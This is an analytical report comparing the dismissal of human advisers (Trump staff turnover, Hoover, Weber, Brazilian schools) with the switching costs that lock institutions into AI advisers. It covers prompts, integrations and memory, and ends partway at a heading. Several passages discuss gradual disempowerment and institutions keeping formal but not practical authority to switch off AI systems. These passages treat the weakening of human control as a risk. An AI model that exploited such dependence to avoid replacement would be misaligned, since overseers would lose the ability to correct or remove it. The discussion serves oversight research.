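# Human adviser turnover and institutional lock-in to AI advisers

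## What does the power to dismiss an adviser do for a leader?

An adviser gives information, analysis or recommendations to a leader, such as a minister, a general or a company board, who formally makes the decision. Advisers have always held some power over leaders, because leaders act on what they hear, and the usual protection against that power is the leader's ability to dismiss them. Governments and companies now get some of their advice from AI systems, which on paper they can also dismiss. How useful that right is depends on what dismissing a human adviser achieves and what an institution must do to get the same result with software.

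If a finance minister stops trusting her chief economist because his forecasts keep favouring the industry he came from, she can ask him to resign, have a deputy cover for a few weeks and appoint someone new. An AI system can be harder to replace. Hers summarises the overnight reports, drafts her answers to parliament and picks out which of four hundred spending requests need a closer look. She has the right to turn it off immediately, but the people who used to read those requests have moved to other jobs, nobody else knows how the system sorts the archive, and parliament expects forty answers on Thursday.

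The provider is the company that trains an AI model and supplies access to it. Each trained release of the model is a model version, which a later release may replace. Turnover is the replacement of advisers or leaders over time for any reason, including old age and lost elections. A switching cost is anything an institution loses or spends once in moving from one adviser to another. The idea comes from the economics of markets. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces such costs to investments, such as learning a software package, that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat for the next. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep an institution with an adviser it would otherwise replace. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) notes that locked-in customers fail to move even when another supplier has become better. Similarly, the higher the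 switching cost, the worse the advice a leader will tolerate before changing advisers.

### Four effects of dismissal

Most obviously, the power to dismiss lets a leader remove a bad adviser, such as a budget director whose figures keep turning out wrong. It is harder to say which advisers are bad. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) examines this question with a mathematical model. A leader must choose a number, such as a tax rate, as close as possible to a correct value that she cannot see. She has one rough clue and can pay to consult one or both of two advisers, who each have another. One adviser wants nearly what she wants but has poorer information. The other has better information but a larger bias, meaning he wants a number further from the correct value. Neither can prove what he knows, so either could lie.

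If the adviser's bias is small, though, a false report pushes the leader's decision further than he would like. He therefore tells the truth as long as his bias is less than half the distance that his report moves her decision. Suppose the correct value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and all the clues are equally good (a simplification of the model). A single adviser's report then moves the decision by 1/4, so he stays honest up to a bias of 1/8. With a second honest adviser, each report carries less weight and moves the decision by only 1/5, so the limit falls to 1/10. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 is therefore honest when he is the only adviser, but his report becomes worthless when the leader adds a second honest one.

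This leads to an odd pattern of dismissals. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader first drops the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she drops the informed adviser and returns to the loyal one. Migrow and colleagues use the result to explain turnover after a change of leader. A newcomer whose views lie far from her predecessor's inherits advisers who have not changed but are suddenly more biased relative to her own aims, and she may do best to let even very competent ones go. If she is unsure where an experienced adviser stands, in the model it can be best to rely on him alone at first and add loyal colleagues once his views prove closer to hers than she had expected. The model includes a fee for each adviser consulted but no switching cost, an omission that matters a good deal for an AI system built into an office's work.

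The power to dismiss also influences advisers who stay. An aide who hopes to keep his post after the election hesitates to bury an awkward report. Wrasai and Swank (2007), in *Policy Makers, Advisers and Reputation*, describe other scholars' argument that an adviser who wants influence over future policy has a reason not to manipulate information today. They then show that the power to replace advisers can backfire, because it may also distort the behaviour of good ones. An honest adviser might, for instance, hold back a sound recommendation because a partisan would have made it too and he fears the leader will take him for one.

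Threatening to dismiss an AI system mainly puts pressure on its provider, which could lose the contract. The threat works only while the provider believes it. A provider that knows its customer cannot leave has less reason to fix what the customer complains about, so lock-in weakens the threat long before anyone tries to dismiss the system.

A new adviser may also see things differently. A health adviser who comes from the hospitals might ask questions that her predecessor, who came from insurance, never considered. Leaders can get some of this variety without firing anybody. Migrow and colleagues mention that the Bush administration had both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it. But people who work together for years tend to converge. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* describes a computer simulation that builds on a well-known 1991 model of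 how organizations learn. In the original model, if members absorb the organization's beliefs too quickly, it has nobody left to learn from. The newer simulation finds that low levels of staff turnover ease this problem. That finding doesn't support replacing the whole staff every year, and simulated staff are very different from those in a real ministry.

Finally, dismissal ends the advantage an adviser gains from knowing more than the leader, though the leader also loses much of what the adviser knew. A cabinet secretary who has attended meetings for twenty years can steer a new minister by choosing what to mention, but his replacement cannot. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argues that real authority depends on who holds the information. A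 leader can therefore keep the right to decide while an adviser makes most of the decisions. The sociologist Max Weber, in a passage that Migrow and colleagues quote, saw the same difficulty in earlier rulers, who wanted to use experts "without having to abdicate in their favor."

Leaders do not always want their successors to have this power, and some deliberately make advisers hard to remove. Swank and Dur (2001), in *Why Do Policy Makers Give (Permanent) Power to Policy Advisers?*, use another model to argue that policy makers are inclined to set up permanent advisory units because these units pull future leaders towards the current leader's preferences.

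### What "firing the AI" can mean

People use this phrase for three acts of very different size.

The smallest change is to replace one model version with another from the same provider. The contract, the stored data and the connections to the office's other software all stay in place. Staff need to check that their written instructions still produce the results they want, since a new version may respond differently to the same wording, and then someone changes a setting. If a leader's complaint is that the old version made too many mistakes, this may be enough. If she distrusts the provider, it helps very little, because the same company trained the replacement.

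Replacing the provider is more work. The institution has to move its data, its instructions, and any record the old system kept of earlier tasks into a form that the new provider's model can use. It must also rebuild the software connections, negotiate a contract, probably repeat a security review, and give its staff time to learn how the new system behaves. These are switching costs in Klemperer's sense, meaning investments in one seller that the institution has to make again for another. After the switch, an AI system is still doing the work.

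Giving up AI advice altogether removes that comfort, because the work has to go back to people and there may be too few left who can do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that once a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it begins before machines have taken over the task. Years after its last round of hiring, an institution could find that it can no longer turn to people instead, even though no one decided to give up that option.

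This order of difficulty applies only when the AI system does a large share of the daily work. An office that consults a chatbot twice a week could stop tomorrow, more easily than it could change providers. The order also doesn't apply where an institution's staff have kept practising the work themselves.

### Formal authority and practical ability

The worry about AI advisers can now be stated as a testable claim that an institution can keep formal authority over an AI system but lose the practical ability to do without it.

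Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of this claim, about whole societies. They argue that economies and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they needed human work and cooperation. If AI systems replace that work, economies and states will no longer need people, and people will lose influence even if no AI system ever seizes power. In government, politicians would "ostensibly make the decisions" but use AI systems to find out which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Officials who wanted to check the advice might need other AI systems to do so. Competition would sustain the process because states that held back would risk falling behind. They think rules limiting AI influence would probably only delay the process, because the more a society gives up by following such rules, the stronger the temptation to get round them. They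 describe the loss of influence as potentially "effectively irreversible", but think people can still intervene.

An argument closer to the single office comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who go through the ways in which safeguards against AI disasters could fail. One of those safeguards is the off switch. They observe that an organization may retain both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find it harder and harder to step in, because it has no workable alternative. What counts for them is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", and a nominal right to withdraw it does not settle that. They list six things that shape an institution's capacity to intervene:

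- whether it can locate the process that causes the trouble
- whether it can observe what that process does
- whether somebody has effective authority to act
- whether it can isolate or interrupt the parts involved
- how far important functions depend on the system
- whether an independent fallback exists

The finance minister at the start of this section does well on authority but badly on the last two items in the list. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no numbers to the list, so readers can't use it to tell when dependence has gone too far. They also say the outcome is "not inevitable". Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and tested transition procedures can all make stopping easier. They reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for a loss of influence that people have no realistic means of undoing, which is a far stronger condition than one ministry struggling for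 a month.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the bleaker forecast by Kulveit and colleagues includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so a trend that looked steady can branch or reverse. This seems a fair objection to a forecast for a whole civilization, but it is less reassuring about a single institution. Public anger might force a ministry to drop its AI system, but the ministry would still need someone to write the forty answers by Thursday. Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape how AI spreads.

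The opposing claim is that an AI system should be the easiest adviser to dismiss that any leader has ever had. It has no tenure, severance pay or allies in the legislature, and it will not leak to the newspapers when dismissed. By contrast, the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago describes firing an American civil servant as "time-consuming and difficult", which governments accept for the sake of competence. An administrator can revoke an AI system's access by changing its configuration and, if the office has prepared for it, can send the same requests to a different provider's model with another change. Even the most worried writers accept part of this claim. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if people succeed in controlling them, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, and count this among the reasons states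 will want them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model on known infrastructure is often a practical and effective safeguard.

Both claims can hold for the same system, because an adviser with no means of resisting dismissal may still leave behind work that nobody else can do. The two sides disagree about how much of that work there is and how fast another model or a human team could take it on. Kulveit and colleagues reason from mechanisms, as do Sienicki and Sienicki, and neither group counts the institutions that tried to leave an AI provider and failed. Without such a count, a real attempt, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's AI model Claude, deserves more weight than a single case normally would.

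## How easily have human advisers been removed, and at what cost?

On Friday 6 November 2026, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, President Donald Trump announced on social media that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff the following Monday. *Trump admin officials most likely to exit after devastating GOP defeat* (Parry, 2026) described this as his first major personnel move since the election. Trump later said he had "wanted to make a change" (Hindustan Times, *Trump hints at more White House firings after US midterms defeat*). The appointment required no Senate hearing or vote, and Miller was already deputy chief of staff.

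J. Edgar Hoover had no more legal protection than Wiles. But he ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in the job, even though at least one president wanted him gone. Removing a human adviser can take a weekend or be impossible in practice, and the law explains only part of the difference.

### Staff who serve at a leader's pleasure

Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, tracks turnover among a president's most influential aides, whom she calls the "A Team". They work in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, the budget office and the National Security Council. Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) put turnover in this group at 37% on 17 June 2026. An update on 30 September put it at 56%, according to IBTimes UK's *'He Needs to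 Clean House'*. Brookings follows 68 aides, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026), so about 13 left in those fifteen weeks. Wiles left later and is in neither figure.

Tenpas drew the A Team from lists of influential staff that the magazine *National Journal* published in the first year of five presidencies between 1981 and 2009. Brookings' *Why is Trump's staff turnover higher than the 5 most recent presidents?* (2018) explains that for 2017, she and the journalist Madison Alder kept every job title that had appeared on at least two of the lists. Tenpas then added 19 new senior posts, for a total of 64. A post counts as turned over when its first holder resigns, loses the job or moves to another government job.

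The figures count each post only once, so they miss some of the turnover. In 2017 the White House had three or four communications directors, depending on whether one counts Sean Spicer, who was also press secretary, but the figures include only one change. They also count promotions as turnover, so they overstate how many people a president pushed out. Trump's officials dispute the method, according to IBTimes UK's *Pushed or Jumping?* (2026).

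Earlier presidents lost far fewer senior aides in their first year. In the table below, the 2025 figure comes from NPR's *Less personnel drama but still sky high turnover*, and the others come from Donnelly's *Trump's Staff Turnover Is the Highest for Any Presidency in Decades* (2018). NPR gives 35% for 2017, one percentage point higher than Donnelly's figure.

| President and first year | Senior posts turned over |
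|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, 1981 | 17% |
| Bill Clinton, 1993 | 11% |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 6% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9% |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 34% |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 29% |

Turnover among Trump's senior aides reached 85% in his first term. Brookings' *And then there were ten* lists the ten original aides who remained at that point, including Stephen Miller. Even an office that loses most of its senior people can keep a few advisers for a long time.

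Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) classifies 40% of departures in 2025 as forced resignations, down from more than half in 2017. With 68 posts and 29% turnover, that comes to about eight people, all of them on the National Security Council staff. A leader who can fire any adviser may still prefer to give them another job. After Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a group chat about air strikes in Yemen, Trump made him ambassador to the United Nations.

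Brookings suggests that hiring for loyalty also helped lower the turnover rate, because aides whom the president's team had picked for agreeing with him had less to quarrel about. If so, low turnover can mean that a leader has screened out disagreement in advance, and so loses some of the variety that new advisers might have brought.

Quick dismissals can still cause problems. Tenpas points out that someone has to find and train a replacement while colleagues cover the work. The departing aide also takes with them personal ties to members of Congress, party leaders and journalists, which a successor may never rebuild. Close colleagues often leave too, because a new chief of staff usually wants to choose their own deputy. She also accepts that some turnover is healthy, since it removes poor performers and can encourage the people who stay.

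Within about a month in the summer of 2026, Trump lost his press secretary, his White House counsel, his liaison to Congress and a deputy national security adviser, Andy Baker, who had taken part in negotiations with Iran. The Straits Times' *White House exodus poses new challenge for Trump at pivotal time* reported that existing officials took over from Baker and the counsel, while the White House had named nobody for the other two jobs. Marc Short, who served in Trump's first administration, thought that loyalty tests had shrunk an already small pool of candidates. The historian and former White House aide Tevi Troy said in Mint's *Why are Trump's top White House aides leaving?* that aides who have earned a president's trust are difficult to replace. A White House spokeswoman responded that the movement was "bigger than any one staff member". The White House kept operating, and neither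 side quantified the effect of the departures.

Turnover has also been high in the departments. NBC Palm Springs' *Trump's Second-Term Administration Sees Record Turnover Among Senate-Confirmed Officials, Report Finds* (2026) reports a count by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that studies the federal government. In the first 18 months of Trump's second term, 27 Senate-confirmed officials left the Cabinet departments, compared with 11 in the same period of his first. Chris Piper of the Partnership argued that turnover on this scale "concentrates power in the president". Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority implies that advisers who know more than their leader can steer him. But a department full of newcomers has trouble steering or resisting a president.

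The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* reports 934 departures under Trump among political appointees who need no Senate vote, more than twice the number under Obama or Biden. It attributes part of the difference to the number of such appointees Trump had hired, which was the highest in at least forty years.

### Officials with legal protection

White House aides have no legal claim to their jobs, but Congress has made some other officials harder to fire. It usually does this with a "for-cause" rule, which lets the president remove an official only for a reason such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices overruled that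 decision and held that Trump could dismiss an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, at will.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president. The majority concluded that anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to remove them. The FTC issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, all of which the Court regards as executive acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

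The ruling changed nothing for chiefs of staff or national security advisers, whom presidents could already dismiss. It concerns officials who exercise executive power themselves, such as FTC commissioners, who do much more than advise. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also do much more than advise, but the Court treated them differently that day.

Trump had tried to dismiss one of those governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud from before her appointment. The Court ruled five to four that she could stay for now. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, gives a narrower account, which seems safer. He reports that the Court refused to lift a lower court's order while the lawsuit continues, because the administration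 had not let Cook answer the allegation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that the ruling left open whether Trump could lawfully remove her for cause. However, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's argument would in effect turn the protection into at-will employment.

*Slaughter* may affect advice more if courts extend it to career civil servants, who prepare much of the analysis that reaches political leaders. The Congressional Research Service thinks the decision could affect their tenure, though the Court did not decide the point. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad" and makes no exception for civil service protections. She added that other precedents still protect federal workers.

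The administration has also tried to make the same officials easier to dismiss. An executive order of January 2025 revived a plan from Trump's first term under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The plan lets a president move career officials whose work influences policy into a category where they can no longer use the ordinary procedures to appeal against dismissal. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment rules, issued a final regulation in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the federal workforce. The president still had to choose the posts in a further order before anyone was reclassified. Officials in this category remain career staff and do not automatically leave with the president, but they have much less protection against dismissal.

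Removing officials can also be far easier than replacing them when a president can fire them alone but needs the Senate's consent to fill their seats permanently. In the first year of his second term, Trump fired or tried to fire 18 members of boards and commissions whom the law protected from being fired without cause. Brookings reports that the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who have lost their jobs, then went several months without enough members to decide cases.

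### J. Edgar Hoover and the ten-year limit

Hoover led the Bureau of Investigation, which became the FBI in 1935, from 1924 until his death in 1972. Eight presidents, from Calvin Coolidge to Richard Nixon, had the power to remove him.

Some presidents wanted to keep J. Edgar Hoover as FBI director. Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* (2022) stresses how popular he was for most of his career, with the public and with politicians of both parties, and how skilfully he built the bureau. He was also useful to presidents. The Church Committee, a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had obtained political intelligence from the FBI and other government agencies. When Hoover approached the compulsory retirement age of 70, Lyndon Johnson signed an order exempting him.

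Presidents also had reason to fear what Hoover knew. In March 1962 he had lunch with John F. Kennedy, shortly after the FBI had documented Kennedy's contacts with a woman who was also close to a Mafia boss. There is no reliable record of their conversation, though many people have assumed that Hoover used it to secure his job. The evidence does not fully support the popular story that he openly blackmailed one president after another.

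The evidence is better for Nixon. His administration had asked the FBI to tap the phones of officials and journalists, and in 1971 a senior FBI official, William Sullivan, warned that Hoover might use the records against the president. The White House had the records moved out of the bureau. That autumn Nixon met Hoover, hoping Hoover would offer to retire. Hoover did not, and Nixon could not bring himself to ask. In October Nixon worried aloud, in a conversation recorded by his taping system, that Hoover might bring the whole administration down with him.

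Nixon could legally dismiss Hoover and privately wanted to, but the consequences he expected stopped him, which is what this comparison means by lock-in. His own requests had helped create the problem, because each secret favour from the FBI gave Hoover something else to reveal. Presidents who were happy with Hoover were not locked in, however long he stayed, so his 48 years as director overstate how often dismissal failed.

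Congress responded with two laws. The first, passed in 1968 while Hoover was still in office, required the Senate to confirm future FBI directors. The second, passed in 1976, limited each director to a single ten-year term. A term limit is especially useful against somebody like Hoover because he has to leave on a fixed date, so no leader needs the courage to fire him.

An FBI director can be dismissed before the ten-year limit. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, about six years into his term. Trump dismissed James Comey in May 2017, after less than four years, while the FBI was investigating possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia. The law placed no condition on either decision. Congress can also extend the limit, as it did in 2011 when it passed a special law to let Robert Mueller stay for two more years. A term limit of this kind stops an adviser from becoming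 permanent, but it does not protect one whose findings a leader dislikes.

### Weber on the permanent administration

Hoover was one man, so the problem ended when he died. Max Weber was more interested in what happens when a leader depends on a whole administration, which he described in *Economy and Society*, published by his widow in 1922.

In Weber's account of modern offices, each official has specialist training, handles a small part of a larger task and becomes good at it through long practice. Officials record what they have learned in files and procedures. A group of capable amateurs could not quickly replace them, because it would lack the training, the routine and the knowledge of how the parts fit together. If the officials stopped working, the services that everyone relies on would stop too. Weber concludes that a fully developed bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures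 to destroy.

Weber thought that a minister facing trained officials is an amateur among experts, whether voters, a parliament or a king put him there. The officials can increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. He thought even the Russian tsar could seldom achieve anything lasting that his bureaucracy opposed.

But an administration may be indispensable to its rulers and still serve almost any of them. Weber observes that an occupying army can keep a country's officials at work by changing only the people at the top, and that French officials had carried on through every change of regime since Napoleon. He compares the individual official to a cog in a machine that somebody else sets in motion, easy to replace even though the organization is not.

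Weber also warns against treating indispensability as power. If being necessary were enough, he argues, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. Officials become powerful when leaders need them and lack the knowledge to check their work, or when the officials can act together. Someone who argues that a leader can't do without an adviser therefore still has to show that the adviser, or somebody behind the adviser, can exploit that dependence.

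The United States was a partial exception to the claim that trained administrations are indispensable. For much of the nineteenth century, winning parties replaced government officeholders with their own supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber argued that this wasteful system survived because the country's enormous economic opportunities let it tolerate bad administration for a while. Leaders therefore depend less on experts when their institutions can tolerate more disorder, but Weber expected that tolerance to shrink as the work became more technical.

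### The case for advisers whom leaders cannot fire

Governments have often deliberately made advisers harder to remove by giving them security of tenure. The main argument is that officials who could be dismissed at any time have a reason to soften bad news. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, whose 1854 report shaped the British civil service, wanted permanent officials who were subordinate to ministers but had enough "independence, character, ability, and experience" to advise and even influence them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Humphrey's Executor*, doubting that an official could remain independent of someone who could remove them at will.

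Recent American dismissals give this argument some support. Less than a week into his second term, Trump fired 16 inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and fraud inside government departments. Earlier presidents had generally let inspectors general stay on when administrations changed. Brookings also reports that Trump fired Billy Long, who ran the Internal Revenue Service, and Susan Monarez, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both of whom he had nominated, because they had "failed to toe the line". During Trump's first term, Dan Coats resigned as director of national intelligence after the president had grown tired of his reports. An official who watched this could reasonably conclude that disagreement is risky.

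These cases show that people can lose their jobs for candour, but they don't show that tenure would have improved the advice. Protecting officials from being fired for honesty makes it equally hard to fire them for laziness, or for quietly obstructing a policy that voters chose. This is roughly the administration's argument for Schedule Policy/Career. Hoover is also an awkward example for supporters of tenure, because he was as secure as any official in American history and used much of that security to protect his own position.

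In Wrasai and Swank's model, the threat of replacement can lead even honest advisers to hold back sound recommendations. This gives the candour argument a firmer basis than anecdotes do, but it doesn't show how much tenure a government should grant. One common compromise is to give different advisers different terms. A minister chooses a few political aides who leave with her, while career officials stay through changes of minister and can tell her what went wrong the last time someone tried the same idea. A fixed term is a similar compromise. Federal Reserve governors serve for up to 14 years, long enough to outlast the president who chose them, and then have to leave.

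### What turnover cost Brazilian schools

Most claims about the harm done by turnover rest on stories from offices where nobody can measure the quality of the work. Schools are easier to study because pupils take tests. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) uses test scores to estimate what happens when a new party takes over a Brazilian municipal government.

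Brazilian municipalities run many of the country's schools, and a new mayor's party can often influence who works in them. Voters may throw out a mayor when the schools are already getting worse, so simply comparing towns that changed party with towns that did not would be misleading. Akhtari and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 municipal election with towns where it narrowly won. These towns should closely resemble each other, so later differences between them are probably due to the change of party.

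After a change of party, municipal schools replaced more of their headteachers and teachers. Pupils across whole school systems then scored between 0.05 and 0.08 standard deviations lower on tests. If scores follow a bell curve, this small drop would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 47th or 48th percentile.

The researchers also examined non-municipal schools in the same towns. A new mayor could not replace the staff at these schools, and the change of party had no detectable effect on them. A local recession or other town-wide shock is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in scores at municipal schools. Akhtari and colleagues conclude that political turnover can damage public services when their staff are not shielded from politics.

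The comparison provides weaker evidence about why scores fell. A new party may change budgets, suppliers or teaching programmes in municipal schools when it replaces staff, so staff turnover is a likely cause but perhaps not the only one. The results also come from close races and may not hold for landslides. Test scores don't measure any benefits a town gained by removing a party its voters no longer wanted.

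Teachers and headteachers are not advisers either, and a town hall that replaces many of them at once makes a much larger change than a president who replaces one aide. But teaching is a common profession with standard training, and many people in other towns can do it. If replacing staff explains even part of the fall in scores, turnover can measurably harm an institution even when qualified replacements are easy to find.

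## What makes an AI adviser costly to replace?

An AI adviser is hard to replace because of what the institution has built around it and what the institution stopped doing for itself once it had the model. Finding a successor is easy. A ministry that wants a different model can have one answering questions the same afternoon, because several companies sell access to anyone with an account, whereas a Brazilian town that loses its headteachers has to find new ones.

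### How much bad advice a leader will put up with

Suppose a better adviser would be worth g more each month than the present one, and replacing the present one costs S once. If the leader has T months left in office, the better adviser is worth gT more to her in total, so she benefits overall only if gT is greater than S. The present adviser can therefore fall short of the alternative by up to S/T every month before the leader gains anything by replacing it.

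The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that switching costs as much as six months of good advice is worth.

| Months the leader has left | Monthly shortfall she tolerates |
|---|---|
| 48 | 12.5% |
| 24 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

A leader with six months left has no reason to replace even an adviser that is no better than having none. She might stop reading its reports, but a new adviser wouldn't help her enough to justify the switch. If the changeover takes three months and brings no benefit until it is finished, the same is true with nine months left. By comparison, if replacing a human aide means losing one month's worth of advice, a leader with 24 months left tolerates a shortfall of only about 4% in the aide's advice.

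This is the switching-cost theory of Klemperer and of Farrell and Klemperer, applied to advice. In its simplest version, a seller can charge more than an equally good rival by up to the customer's cost of moving. The tolerated loss is that amount spread over the months the leader has left, and a provider can use it up through higher prices, worse service or both. In the theory, sellers are also restrained by the need to attract new customers. That restraint should be fairly strong here, because a ministry usually uses the same model version as thousands of other customers, and a provider that let it deteriorate would lose sales to people who are not locked in. Prices are easier to vary between customers, which matters when the first contract was cheap.

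The formula implies that turnover among human leaders can protect an AI adviser. A department that expects to use an adviser for ten years should replace it if it falls short by more than 5%. With the same switching cost, a minister who expects to stay for two years would tolerate a shortfall of up to 25%. If the adviser falls short by 15%, each minister in turn can sensibly decide to keep it, leaving the department with a poor adviser for a decade. A permanent official deciding on the department's behalf, or a minister who cared about her successors, would use the longer period and replace the adviser.

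All of this assumes that the leader knows g, which she usually doesn't. She can estimate it by giving a rival model the same questions for a few weeks, but a fair comparison takes some work, as the next few pages show.

### Instructions written for one model

A prompt is the written instructions given to a model, such as "list every request that exceeds last year's figure by a tenth and quote the paragraph that justifies it". Staff usually improve a prompt by trial and error, adding a sentence whenever the output goes wrong. After a year, the prompt is tailored to one model's particular weaknesses.

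*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which sets out a company's procedure for replacing models that providers withdraw, treats the prompt and the model as a pair. A replacement model tested with the old prompt may look worse than it is. An institution has to adapt the prompt before it can compare the two models fairly, so it must do part of the work of switching to learn whether switching is worthwhile.

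Experimental results differ on how much the tuning still helps after a switch to another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for each of eleven models on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than the receiving model's ordinary performance, so the benefit of the tuning was mostly lost but the transferred prompts did little harm.

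The results in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) vary far more. The experiment cut prompts to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then ran them on five others. Prompts shortened for gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Those shortened for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none. Full-length prompts may be more likely to work on other models than ones stripped to the minimum. Still, an office that has never tried its prompts on another model can't tell which of these results it would get.

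Rewriting prompts for a new model takes time and skill, even when a team has prepared for it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of Tursio, a business application, moved it to newer models. They had built a representative set of tests beforehand, but the move still took significant effort. The newer models needed more structured instructions, and prompts that had been a few lines long grew to a page. This is a nuisance for an office with five prompts, but an office with three hundred, many of them saved in personal folders by staff who have since left, could spend weeks just finding them all.

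### Connections to files and software

A model can only work with what other software passes to it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the connections a customer has to set up: links to other companies' applications, tools built into automated workflows, and the passwords and access rules that control which files the model may open. Setting these up takes time, and some of the work is specific to one provider.

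The best measurements of the work needed to replace a model come from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google withdrew a model their software relied on. The typical size of the change depended heavily on what the software did.

| What the application does | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
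|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and shows the answers | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves material from stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model given extra training on the customer's data | 14 | 693 |

The last row is much larger because the extra training, known as fine-tuning, was done on the withdrawn model and has to be repeated on its replacement. Only 62 of the changes were of this kind, so the figure is rough. The finance minister's system, which searches an archive and drafts answers from it, would probably fall in the third row.

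A competent programmer can write 155 lines in a few days, so lock-in would hardly exist if code were the only obstacle to switching. But Kim's line count leaves out the meetings, tests and approvals that a large institution adds to every change. Many projects on GitHub are also small, and most of the moves Kim found were to another model from the same provider, which is easier than changing providers.

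Kim's figures on the timing of the changes are more worrying than those on their size. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the provider had shut the model down, and the median change came 39 days after. Some of those applications were no longer in active use, and some developers were only tidying up old code. Even so, developers of live software often left a fix of half a dozen lines until something broke. The fix took too little work to explain the delay. An institution might likewise be unable to leave its provider quickly because nobody had prepared, even though preparing would have taken little effort.

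### The record of past work

Whether an institution can keep an AI adviser's memory of past work after dropping the provider depends on how the system stores it.

Some of what an AI adviser accumulates is ordinary records, such as past conversations, uploaded documents and notes. These are easy to copy if the provider offers a way to export them. ChatGPT, for example, lets individual users download their past conversations. The system may also condense those records into a profile of the minister's preferences, or a summary of why the department turned down a bridge three years ago. The provider may or may not let the customer export this material, and a rival model may use it differently. Fine-tuning stores information in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the provider keeps its models closed, the customer can't take those weights to another provider. Taboga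 judges that accumulated history and the personalisation built on it do not move easily between providers.

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that an AI system's memory of past conversations is itself a source of power. Two people who work together both forget most of what they said, so neither can use the past against the other very effectively. An AI system that keeps everything removes that balance, and its advantage grows with every conversation. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan and the provider cites archived conversations that the customer has no record of. Their paper is about consumers and offers a theory without data, but the mechanism should apply to offices too. If only the system can explain why a department rejected a proposed bridge, staff have to ask it.

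Learned preferences can technically move from one model to another. *Don't Start Over* (2026) presents a method that converts personalised prompts made for one model into prompts for another, without going back to the user's original data. Prediction error was 0.9348 at the start of a chain of models and 0.9277 at the end, so repeated moves did not degrade the information. Anyone can download and inspect the models used, which include Llama and Gemma. A provider of a closed model would have to allow the access that such a method needs, and it has little commercial reason to help customers leave.

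An institution can avoid most of the difficulty of replacing an AI adviser by keeping the original documents and conversations on its own computers. It would lose the old system's summaries, but a new model could write new ones. This works only for what the institution thought to save. The institution would still need to decide who may read the saved record after a change of leader.

### Tests and approvals

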